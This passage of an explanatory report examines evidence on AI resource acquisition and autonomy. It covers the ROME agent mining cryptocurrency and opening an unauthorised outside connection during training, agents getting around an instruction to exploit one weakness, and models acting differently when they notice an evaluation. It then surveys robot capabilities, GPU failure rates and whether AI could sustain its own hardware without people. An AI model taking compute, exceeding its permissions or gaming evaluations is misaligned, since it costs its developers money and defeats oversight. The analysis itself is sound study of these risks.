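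But a violation in this experiment is any useful breach of a rule, not just taking compute or money. A low average rate could still mean many incidents if a company runs enough tasks, and one agent's discovery might spread to the others if they could communicate.

### Cryptocurrency mining during training

The agent that mined cryptocurrency is called ROME. Its developers built it on Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, and trained it partly by reinforcement learning to carry out long programming tasks. They describe the incident in a few paragraphs of *Let It Flow* (2025), a long technical report.

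The developers first learned of the problem early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from their training servers. These included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by performing calculations. The developers suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. When the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, they compared the times of the alerts with their own records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs contained the commands it had issued.

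The agent had used processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, which raised the developers' costs. It had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. According to the developers, no prompt mentioned either activity, and the agent did not need either to complete its tasks.

This last detail makes ROME a weaker example of instrumental convergence than it first appears. The developers call the behaviours "instrumental side effects", but if mining didn't help with the task, it is unclear what goal it was instrumental to. Mining makes sense for an agent that has some use for money, but ROME's tasks were things like repairing software, and its training gave it no obvious way to spend coins on them. The incident is also hard to explain as reward hacking, unless mining somehow raised ROME's score.

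The mining could be the stronger kind of evidence, showing that an agent pursued money for some purpose of its own. It could also be a result of trial and error. An agent in reinforcement learning tries many actions, so a long training run will contain plenty that served no purpose. If an agent started a mining program in 1 episode out of 100,000, a million episodes would contain about ten cases. Or the agent may have run a software package in which somebody had hidden a mining program, as criminals sometimes do. The logs would then show the agent issuing the command that started the mining, even though it wasn't trying to earn anything. The developers don't suggest this, and they describe the agent as acting "proactively", which counts against it, but their evidence doesn't rule it out.

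Their description of the incident doesn't give the number of episodes, the processor time used or the amount of money involved. It also doesn't identify who would have received the coins or quote any of the agent's reasoning. If the coins went to an account that the agent had set up, that would be hard to explain as an accident. An address that came with a downloaded package would instead point to an outside criminal. Without such details, ROME is good evidence that an agent in training can use a lot of compute for something nobody wanted, but weak evidence about why.

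### Looking for goals beyond the task

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that He and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how often a model shows convergent behaviours such as avoiding shutdown and copying itself. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) uses it to test how easily a short instruction at the end of the prompt can change the result. Qwen3-30B Instruct showed these behaviours in 81.69% of cases when the instruction favoured them and in 2.82% when it discouraged them.

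A few words changed the result by 79 percentage points, which suggests that much of what the benchmark measures is instruction-following. Neither figure is the rate for a model that hasn't been pushed in either direction, which we would need to estimate propensity. The high figure could come entirely from role-play, because a model told to act like a power-seeking machine can do so without any tendency to seek power. The benchmark's main examples also concern survival and copying, which can involve taking compute, but a high score doesn't mean that a model would acquire resources in general.

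The study gives reason to doubt that larger models are harder to control in this respect. Given the instruction discouraging the behaviour, larger models trained to follow instructions showed it less often than smaller ones. *Steerability* treats this responsiveness as a dilemma, especially for models that anyone can download and modify, because whatever makes it easy for a developer to turn the behaviour off may also make it easy for an attacker to turn it on.

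AISI looked for evidence of models copying themselves unprompted and, when it published the RepliBench figures, said there was "not yet evidence" of spontaneous attempts, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. That statement predates the Hugging Face incident. Such attempts are also easier to miss than to find. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts for a different problem, models deliberately underperforming in tests. It found no sign of this, but in a few cases a model noticed that it was being evaluated and acted differently. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer in a benchmark than it is in use.

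The low rate under a discouraging instruction may not carry over to long tasks either. OpenAI's agents were told to use one weakness and nothing else, and they went to great lengths to get around that instruction. They had days to work, real tools, other agents to learn from and, in many cases, no honest way to succeed. A benchmark that leaves out those conditions can't measure how well a single line in a prompt would restrain agents despite them.

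## Which physical tasks can robots do without people in 2026?

Robots in 2026 can drive taxis, inspect undersea cables and move goods around warehouses with little human help. People still do most work that involves handling varied objects, especially in places not set up for robots. An AI system that controlled robots could therefore do some physical work without anyone's cooperation, but it would eventually need a person to do something the robots couldn't.

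A robot can work "without people" in several senses. Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements, such as welding the same joint on one car frame after another. Nobody steers them, but they can't adapt if the frame is in the wrong place. An autonomous robot perceives its surroundings and chooses its own movements. In *teleoperation*, a person controls the robot from a distance, so the work still takes human skill and time. *Remote assistance* takes much less of both, because the robot acts on its own and requests advice only when it is unsure.

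*Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI by Rivière and Denain (2026), rated how well autonomous robots do 14 tasks. It found four in commercial use, at least as pilots: picking goods in warehouses, delivering food, carrying people around large buildings and inspecting things underwater. Of these, only warehouse picking is mainly about handling objects. The other ten, including sorting packages, folding laundry, cooking and assembling furniture, were still largely in the laboratory.

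### From camera image to movement

Many of the newest robots run on a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Developers usually start with a model that already connects pictures to words, then train it on recordings of robots at work. RT-2, an early example, represented movements as tokens, the small units in which language models process text. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) says this helped RT-2 generalise to new objects and instructions. Some newer models instead start with random numbers and refine them into a smooth path for the arm.

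The model typically plans only a short stretch of movement at a time. It takes in the latest images, produces the next few positions for the gripper, and repeats the process as the scene changes. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt, Meister and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that worked this way in a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. It had a camera on each wrist and another on the work cell. The arms needed 500 commands a second, and to keep the motion smooth and accurate, the model had to compute each new stretch of movement while the arms were still carrying out the last one.

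The robot learned by imitation. People teleoperated the arms with a virtual-reality headset and recorded 2,535 demonstrations, about 10 hours' worth. The engineers used these to adapt a general model called π0.5. This kind of training can only teach movements that people can perform well through the robot. A human packer would shake each bag to settle its contents, but the engineers gave up on shaking because it was hard to teleoperate and because the model used only the current image and had no memory of how many times it had already shaken the bag.

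### Why handling objects is hard

Robots are better at navigating than at handling objects, and Rivière and Denain give the precision required as one reason. A robot that is 10 centimetres off course can still cross a room, but it can't pick up a glass if its reach is off by that much. It also has to grip the glass hard enough to lift it without breaking it, and a camera doesn't measure force directly. Contact is hard to simulate too, so practice in a simulator carries over to the real world less reliably for handling than for navigation.

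Robot training data is scarce because few people had recorded the exact movements of a robot arm before anyone wanted to train one, whereas language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. Even a large collection of robot data may not cover the conditions in a new building. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), an imitation-learning model called ACT succeeded in 18% of trials under conditions like those in its training and 8% under unfamiliar ones. The size of the drop is uncertain because each task had only five trials and the two sets of tasks differed.

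A small change in layout can affect a robot's performance as much as the choice of model. In *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a test of robots that move objects between bins, swapping the side on which the camera and bin stood changed one model's completion rate by 22 percentage points.

Robots also change as they work. Zhu and Cai point out that calibration drifts, materials wear and motors respond with a delay, so two supposedly identical machines may need different movements to carry out the same instruction. Some physical mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone the way a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file.

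### How errors compound

Suppose a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the job. If failures are independent, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. For a 20-step job, 98% reliability per step gives a 67% chance of finishing, and 99.9% gives a 98% chance.

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
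| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Errors compound when later steps in a task depend on earlier ones. If a robot performs each of the 20 steps in a pump repair correctly 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the repair, it will fix the pump only about 36% of the time. A robot that folds shirts with the same reliability would still fold about 19 out of 20 correctly, because a mistake on one shirt doesn't affect the others.

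Recovery can matter as much as accuracy. If a robot with 98% reliability per step notices every failure and gets one independent second try, its success rate rises to 99.96% for each step and 99% for the 20-step job. A second try doesn't help if the first attempt broke something or the robot repeats its mistake. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), a comparison of four models on a low-cost arm, found that unstable movement was a dominant source of failure and recommended measuring recovery as well as success.

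### Warehouses and factories

Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm, picks and stows items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. It signals for human help in the rare cases it can't handle, but Rivière and Denain don't report how often this happens. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put the reliability of such systems above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%.

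*Pickalo* (2026) describes a low-cost system, built specifically to pick parts from bins, that succeeded in 96% to 99% of grasps at about 600 picks an hour. At that speed, a 99% success rate means a failure about every 10 minutes, while 99.9% would mean one about every 100 minutes. Not every failure needs a person, since the robot can often try again.

General models do much worse at similar work. *PhAIL* is useful evidence because the company that ran it, Positronic Robotics, had made none of the four models it tested, and the operator didn't know which model was running. All four had the same 13 hours of demonstrations. A person teleoperating the same arm averaged 10.5 seconds per item, while the best two models averaged about 77 seconds. These averages count a lost item as 240 seconds, so they reflect failures as well as slowness. The operator stopped the robot for safety in 2.0% of episodes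 with the safest model and 18.6% with the least safe. Developers could probably improve these results by tuning each model, but the hardware didn't cause the slowness, because a person could work the same arm seven times faster.

Robots do better when engineers build the whole system around one job. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a robot inserted and soldered cables on 108 motors in about 5 hours 10 minutes. It succeeded in 322 of 324 operations, or 99.4%. Each motor needed three operations, so at that rate about 98% of motors would have no failures. The robot took 159 seconds per motor excluding safety pauses and slowdowns, or 172 seconds when the full run time is divided by the number of motors. An experienced worker took 141 seconds.

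In the Siemens trial, the robot had a simple job with more variation. It had to take a transparent bag from a pile and tuck it into a box so that the lid would close flat. Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues write that the success rate "did not meet expectations" but give no overall figure. In 65% of the failed attempts, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, and in 23% the robot picked up more than one bag. The failure percentages are multiples of one thirteenth, which would fit either 13 or 26 failures in each trial of about 30 bags. Even 13 failures would leave a person with many boxes to repack.

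### Humanoid robots

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing quickly, but estimates of the total differ. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. The head of a Chinese industry body claimed that China alone shipped more than 40,000 in the same period (廖, 2026). The two counts may include different kinds of machines.

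Most of these robots don't do jobs that people would otherwise do. Counterpoint assigns more than 60% of shipments to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, 19% to services such as guiding visitors, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a lower total of about 19,100 shipments, but puts over 70% in industrial and commercial use. "Commercial" could include entertainment, such as a robot hired to dance at a shop opening, so the two sources may conflict less than they seem to.

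Marco Wang, an analyst at the market research firm Interact Analysis, estimates that only about 10% of the humanoid robots made in 2025 did real-world work, mostly in small trials that depended on subsidies or ties between companies. Wang expects most near-term deployments to be semi-autonomous, with remote human control or fixed rules for some tasks (Wang, 2026, *Humanoid robot production surges*).

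The best-known results come from the manufacturers. International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026) reports that Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours during an 11-month pilot at a BMW plant, or about one part every 50 seconds. The figures don't show how often a person stepped in. In an hour-long uncut demonstration, another Figure robot sorted packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%, at about a quarter of an average worker's speed. CATL, a battery maker, claims 99% reliability and human speed for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs. If true, this is more impressive, because the connectors are on flexible cables that twist and sag.

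### Homes

A factory can keep its lighting, boxes and parts the same, but a household robot has to deal with new pans, moved furniture and half-full dishwashers. Laundry is one of the tasks closest to practical use. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, reports 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans, and one of its models folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home.

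DYNA Robotics has stronger evidence of sustained operation, though from laundries rather than homes. The company reports that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human intervention. It also folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months. The napkin success rate implies about five bad folds, none of which would have affected the next napkin.

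Jobs that combine several tasks remain much harder. Rivière and Denain found no robot that could load the dishwasher, put things away and wipe the surfaces in one kitchen. In cooking demonstrations, people had already peeled and cut the ingredients. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots on campuses and in offices for six months but acknowledged that many unusual cases needed a person to control the robot remotely. 1X's home robot NEO did not appear to be autonomous when it watered plants in a demonstration.

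### Robotaxis

Waymo's cars are probably the clearest case of robots that work among the public without a person at the controls. The company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove there.

People still help self-driving taxis remotely. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* reports that in February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines, for 3,000 vehicles. A car's software sends a request for help with a blocked lane or unexpected construction, for example, and can accept or reject the advice. A US-based team deals with collisions and the police.

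Waymo had not published how often its cars ask for help, but its staffing limits how much help they can get. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 1,680 hours a day, or about 34 minutes per car. The time spent helping must be lower, because assistants also wait between requests. Even so, without assistants some cars might stop within a day, since a car may need only a few seconds of advice but be stuck without it.

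The number of robotaxis per remote operator depends heavily on the company and the place. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) reports that the Chinese company WeRide has 40 vehicles per operator, up from 10 a year earlier, while Pony AI has 20. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide had three per operator. Robotaxis also need people for physical work. King's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* (2026) reports that people have to clean up when passengers vomit in driverless cars.

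### Automated laboratories

Laboratories are well suited to automation because their instruments already accept commands and return measurements. Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4, searched technical documents, wrote code and ran chemistry equipment in experiments that included improving a reaction. ChemCrow connected a language model to 18 chemistry tools and carried out selected syntheses. Both studies were peer-reviewed, but people chose the goals and the equipment. Zhu and Cai conclude that there are too few such demonstrations to estimate rare dangers.

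Peer-reviewed work on a microscopy assistant called AILA found that a model's knowledge of the field didn't reliably make it good at running the instrument. The assistant also sometimes departed from its instructions, a behavior its developers called "sleepwalking". Even when a robot can run a procedure without help, people may still need to interpret the result. For example, a January 2026 correction to work from A-Lab, an automated laboratory for making inorganic materials, revised claims about which materials were new and which syntheses had worked.

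Connecting AI agents to equipment is getting easier. In August 2026 Anthropic previewed the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for agents to find and operate laboratory and manufacturing devices. Its partners still needed experts to resolve some physical failures. Zhu and Cai found no published intervention rate to compare with that of robotaxis.

### What a robot hour costs

Rivière and Denain list Unitree's small G1 humanoid at $13,500, NEO at $20,000 or $500 a month, and Figure's humanoid at $130,000. They estimate that Stretch costs $300,000 to $500,000. The purchase price alone is a poor guide to the cost of work, because a slow robot needs more hours and a person may have to watch it.

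If q is the robot's speed as a fraction of a worker's, the cost of getting one human hour's worth of work done is

(robot cost per hour + human help per hour) / q

Suppose a robot lasts three years and works 20 hours a day, 300 days a year, or 18,000 hours in total. A $130,000 robot then costs $7.22 an hour, and a $20,000 robot costs $1.11. Suppose also that a worker or remote operator costs $25 an hour. These illustrative figures leave out electricity, repairs and spoiled goods.

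| How the robot works | $130,000 robot | $20,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| At human speed, one person for 40 robots | $8 | $2 |
| At quarter speed, one person for 40 robots | $31 | $7 |
| At quarter speed, one person for 4 robots | $54 | $29 |
| Teleoperated at human speed | $32 | $26 |

The expensive robot does the job for less than the $25-an-hour worker only when it is fast and rarely needs help. The cheap robot would cost less than the worker even at quarter speed, but only if it could do the same job with little supervision, and nobody has shown that current $20,000 humanoids can. Running a robot for 8 hours a day instead of 20 would multiply the machine cost per hour of work by 2.5.

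Teleoperation can't save money on these figures because each hour of robot work still takes a full hour of a person's time. It could if the operator lived somewhere with much lower wages, and Wang expects it to pay off first there and in dangerous work. Remote assistance is cheaper, but Elektroniktidningen reports that no robotaxi business was profitable in 2026, even with dozens of cars per operator.

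### Will robot models improve as language models did?

Optimists point out that language models improved predictably as developers added data and computing power, and expect robot models to do the same. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) analysed 327 papers and found results consistent with scaling research in other fields. The strongest recent claims come from the company Generalist AI. According to Activant Capital, an investment firm relaying those claims, Generalist's GEN-0 model learned from more than 270,000 hours of real manipulation, and its successor, GEN-1, raised average success on several dexterous tasks from 64% to 99% within about five months.

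If these company figures hold up elsewhere, the drop in failures from 36% to 1% would be very fast progress. Independent evidence also favours broad training over building a separate model for each job. Rivière and Denain cite a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, with 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. In it, a model trained broadly and then adapted to each task matched or beat specialist models on nearly all the tasks.

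Others expect slower progress because of limits in data and hardware. Wang blames immature models, a severe shortage of physical data and poor hardware endurance, and he doesn't expect large-scale commercial use of humanoids until after 2032. An assessment in Fortune (2026) similarly describes humanoids as still expensive to make, fragile and dependent on structured environments. The blog It Can Think, by a robotics researcher, notes that older robot models such as π0.5 stay competitive for longer than older language models do. This is probably because π0.5 learned from tens of thousands of hours of good robot data, which many newer rivals don't have. This supports the optimists' belief that data matters, but it also suggests that progress can't go faster than people collect data.

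Test scores don't clearly show which tasks robots can do without people, because they vary so much with the test. π0.5 succeeded in 45% of trials in *X-World* (2026) but in only 12.7% on the public RoboChallenge benchmark. A newer model scored 82% in the *X-World* trials, and *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports 33.6% for its own model on RoboChallenge. These gains are evidence of progress, though the newer models' developers chose the comparisons, and neither model's score is close to what a warehouse needs.

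Better language models may not help much by themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that existing models already understand instructions and recognise objects well enough for most robots, so a new model rarely removes what limits robots' abilities. But it also thinks a sufficiently capable model might control robots directly or find much better ways to train them, and progress could then speed up suddenly. Forecasts based only on past robot data would miss such a change.

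The disagreement is mostly about whether skills will transfer to new places and objects. Robots are already reliable at several jobs that engineers have prepared them for. If a model stayed 99% reliable on each step in buildings it had never seen, without new demonstrations, that would be strong evidence that skills do transfer. It would still complete only about 82% of jobs with 20 dependent steps unless it could recover from its mistakes.

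### Which tasks still need people

The ratings below describe work in 2026 under the conditions in the last column. They don't cover the upkeep of data centres, chip plants and power grids, which combines many of these tasks. "Human" means that people do all or most of the task, even if a robot has done parts of it in a demonstration.

| Task | Rating | Condition or remaining human role |
|---|---|---|
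| Repeating a fixed weld or placement | Autonomous | Parts arrive in the expected position |
| Inspecting undersea cables and pipes | Autonomous | No handling, and about two hours per battery charge |
| Folding towels and napkins in a laundry | Autonomous, on company figures | Items are simple and uniform |
| Picking varied goods in a warehouse | Autonomous with human backup | People handle rare items and failures |
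| Unloading boxes from containers | Autonomous with human backup | An employee positions the robot |
| Driving a taxi | Autonomous with human backup | Remote staff advise, and others respond to crashes |
| Delivering food | Autonomous with human backup | Small areas, and wheeled robots sometimes get stuck |
| Running a set laboratory procedure | Autonomous with human backup | Experts choose the goal and check the result |
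| Packing loose, flexible items into boxes | Human | The Siemens trial fell short of expectations |
| Connecting cables inside a computer case | Human | Robots have mostly used ports that are easy to reach |
| Cleaning a whole kitchen or cooking from raw ingredients | Human | Robots have done only separate parts |
| Assembling unfamiliar furniture | Human | A person still drove the screws in the best demonstration |
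| Cleaning up after taxi passengers | Human | Fleet workers clean the cars |

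## Could AI systems keep their own hardware running without people?

No AI system in 2026 could keep its own hardware running for long without people. Software already finds many faults in data centres and works around them, but people replace the broken parts, maintain the power supply and make the next chips. Forecasters' guesses about when machines could take over all of this work range from within ten years to never.

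In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that an AI population is *self-sufficient* if it could go on copying itself indefinitely even if every human died. To keep running, the systems would have to maintain their power supply, buildings and chips. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres.

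Cotra's definition covers what people have built as well as what AI can do. A system might be able to run a power station through robots, but if people were still doing that work when they died, the robots might not be built in time.

### What people do along the chain

A power cut can stop a model immediately, while a closed quartz mine matters only when somebody needs new chips. The times in the table are rough estimates.

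| Link | What people do | What machines already do | When a stoppage is felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Repair plants and lines, deliver fuel | Balance supply and demand | Seconds to days, depending on backup |
| Cooling | Replace pumps and filters, fix leaks | Adjust flow and temperature | Minutes to hours |
| Server repair | Swap chips, cables and power supplies | Find faulty servers and move work off them | Months to years |
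| Chip plants | Fix and adjust the production machines | Most routine processing | When old chips need replacing |
| Construction | Most building and wiring on site | A few repetitive tasks | When the system needs more space |
| Mining | Run and maintain the site | Some drilling and haulage | When stocks run out |

Chip plants would be hard to run without people, even though they are highly automated. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a defect.

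Cotra answers that companies would profit from automating those jobs, so they will train AI systems on this knowledge while the workers are still there. She adds that a sufficiently capable system could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Learning this way would work only if the existing chips didn't wear out before the system had learned the job.

Lee also points out that the work is spread across many places. If a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there for the other 1%. Other people climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawl under buildings to connect them.

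Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. She says she doesn't know the real number and would like someone to map the whole chain and track how the number changes. Part of the difficulty is deciding whom to count. A lineworker who repairs the grid serves homes as well as data centres, so counting everyone who contributes overstates how many people the AI systems would need if they were the only customers.

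### What software can repair

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and many GPU faults need no physical repair. *Leto* (2026) distinguishes failures after which the same hardware can resume work from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. For example, an error in a GPU's memory may crash the program using it but leave the chip able to run another. *Leto* cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the program fixed 73% of failures.

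Finding a fault can be harder than fixing it, because the thousands of GPUs in a large training job wait for one another and a single bad one can stall them all. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe how Meta finds faulty servers. They deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, and their diagnostic program identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. Other software then removes faulty servers from the job.

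At 100,000 GPUs, Meta had a failure about every 18 minutes and lost up to 10 of those minutes to restarting, which left 44% of the time for useful training. A new method that restarts only the group of GPUs containing the fault raised that share to 80%. Failures would disrupt an AI system less if it only had to keep running rather than train, because it could answer requests on many separate servers and lose one without stopping the others.

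Some diagnosis still takes people. Meta's staff spent several hours to several days on each investigation into numerical errors, some of them silent, and traced 37 interruptions to seven servers. An AI agent could plausibly take over this work, since it consists of reading records and running tests. Agents might also respond faster than people do. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that one memory error on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, went on for 17 days because no monitoring triggered a reset. Even after a diagnosis, a dead card has to be physically replaced, and people still connect the cables inside a computer case.

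### How fast the chips would fail

Suppose that 9% of the working chips fail each year and nobody replaces any. The share left after t years is

0.91^t

which is 62% after five years and 39% after ten. Treating 9% as a continuous rate gives e^(−0.09t), or 64% after five years.

The 9% comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, added up the 148 that came from GPU faults and the 72 that came from GPU memory, then scaled them to a year:

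(220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 9%

But a GPU that causes an interruption may still work after a restart. If restarting fixed 73% of these faults, as in the study that *Leto* cites, only about 2.4% of the GPUs would need attention each year, and 88% would still be working after five years. The 73% covers failures of every kind, so it may be too high for GPU faults alone.

Newer figures vary widely, largely because they count different things. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs, and 32% of these involved the GPUs or their memory. With eight GPUs in each server, those GPU and memory interruptions come to about 3.3 a year for every 100 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures of all kinds in 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs, a newer type, or about 22 a year for every 100 GPUs.

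*DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest count of parts that someone had to replace. The team built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100 GPUs and ran it for a year. Of 58 incidents, 50 needed only a reset or a restart. The other eight required new parts, only one of which was a GPU. The team had stress-tested the GPUs and discarded the weak ones before starting, which helps explain why only one had to be replaced.

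At the other extreme, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM clusters in which 2% to 5% of hardware failed each month, and the vendor had to repair many of the failures. The last column below shows how much hardware would be left if every counted failure were permanent. Only the failures in the DumpsterCluster figure were all permanent.

| Source of the rate | What it counts | Yearly rate | Left after five years |
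|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | GPUs replaced | 0.8% | 96% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Interruptions from GPUs and their memory | 3.3% | 85% |
| Shilov, from Llama 3 | Interruptions from GPUs and their memory | 9% | 62% |
| IBM, low end | Hardware failures | 22% | 30% |

Shilov also reports an unnamed Google architect's claim that heavily used GPUs last one to three years. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces this claim to what looks like a paid interview, which would have given the architect a financial incentive to sound confident. He points out that Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips in full use, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100 GPUs, which date from 2020. Neither statement gives a failure rate, since an operator can keep a server for years by replacing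 the GPUs inside it.

Goedecke's better evidence is a study of Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, over 95% of GPUs lasted three years. After six years, more than 90% of the GPUs nearest the cold air still worked, compared with just over 60% of those farthest from it. Newer chips draw more power and may not last as long. Still, the Titan data suggest that a sudden wave of failures after three years is unlikely if the cooling keeps working.

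### Parts that many chips share

A GPU is useless without the server, network, power and cooling around it. Five of the eight parts that Cao and colleagues replaced were CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run each server. If those five had been in different servers and nobody had replaced them, 40 of the 128 GPUs would have been idle after a year, although only one GPU had broken. If servers and GPUs kept failing at those rates, about 15% of the servers but 96% of the GPUs would still work after five years. Five failures in one second-hand cluster are too few for a reliable rate, but they show why counting GPUs alone is misleading.

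When more machines share a part, its failure disrupts more of them. Over 855 days, Delta had eight outages that affected the whole system, none of them caused by GPU errors. Cui and colleagues attribute three to the network, two to file storage, two to maintenance and one to power fluctuations caused by a tornado.

Network switches fail less often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that at Alibaba, 0.051% of the switches that serve a rack of machines have a serious fault each month, or about 3% over five years. Alibaba also connects each rack to two switches, so losing one does not cut the rack off.

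Cooling problems accounted for only 2 of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classified, but this was at a company whose staff clean the filters and replace worn pumps before they fail. Nobody has run a large data centre for five years without maintenance, so how often power and cooling would fail is unknown.

For illustration, suppose an unmaintained cooling plant has a 20% chance of stopping for good each year. It then has a 33% chance of still running after five years. If the chips it cools fail at 9% a year, there is a one in three chance that about 62% of them are still usable after five years and a two in three chance that none are. A second plant that could carry the whole load would raise the chance of having any cooling to 55% if the two failed independently, but a flood or power cut would stop both.

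An operator can put off repairs by installing more hardware than it needs. Cao and colleagues kept 10% extra GPUs. Without repairs, a reserve of that size would cover losses for about a year at the 9% rate and almost three years at 3.3%. To still have full capacity after five years at the 9% rate, an operator would need 60% extra. An AI system that prepared well could therefore run for several years without anyone touching its servers, but only if someone or something kept the power and cooling going. It would eventually need new chips.

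### Machines that build machines

To last, a population of machines would have to make everything it uses, including the machines that make those things. If it could, it might also grow very fast. *The industrial explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes how this growth could happen in three stages.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI systems direct them and improve how they do it. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the next stage, robots and other machines replace the human workers. They estimate that, with current physical technology and all mental work automated, the whole stock of factories and robots could copy itself about once a year. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build structures to order. In a later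 podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill call this atomically precise manufacturing and discuss the case for doubling times of a week.

The yearly doubling depends on how much new machinery the existing machinery can make. Let v be the value of new goods that each pound's worth of equipment produces in a year, after paying for materials and energy. Let r be the share of those goods that goes into new equipment, and w the share of equipment that wears out each year. The stock then grows at the rate

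g = r × v − w

and doubles every ln 2 / g years. With invented values of 0.8 for v and 0.1 for w:

| Share put into new equipment | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 11.6 years |
| 50% | 30% | 2.3 years |
| 100% | 70% | 1 year |

The machines are equally productive in every row of the table. Today's economy is closest to the top row, because people consume most of what it makes and there would be nobody to staff extra factories. If it could manufacture its workers too, there would be a reason to move down the table.

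In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) estimates the real values from government statistics. He uses the 2017 US input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, and tables of the buildings and equipment each industry holds. He replaces human workers with robots and chips, which the economy has to produce like any other equipment. He then uses a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow.

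Output doubles roughly once a year, or in well under two years when Binder includes construction time. If half of the output goes to people instead of new equipment, output doubles every 20 months.

Binder also calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. The whole economy takes much longer to double because robots need factories, power stations and materials, which make up most of what must be copied. That is why even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change his result.

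The first doublings would be slower, since today's factories can't run without workers. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. He thinks more people might work in factories during this period because investors would compete for everyone who could build things.

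He thinks raw materials would not stop the growth. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would have little effect. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

Binder's calculation is good evidence that a fully automated economy could grow quickly, but it is little help in predicting when one will exist, because he assumes full automation from the start. Davidson and Hadshar's yearly doubling also depends on that assumption. Money figures also wouldn't show that a skill was missing, since the entries for a chip plant would look the same whether ten people or ten thousand knew how to fix its machines.

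### The last few tasks

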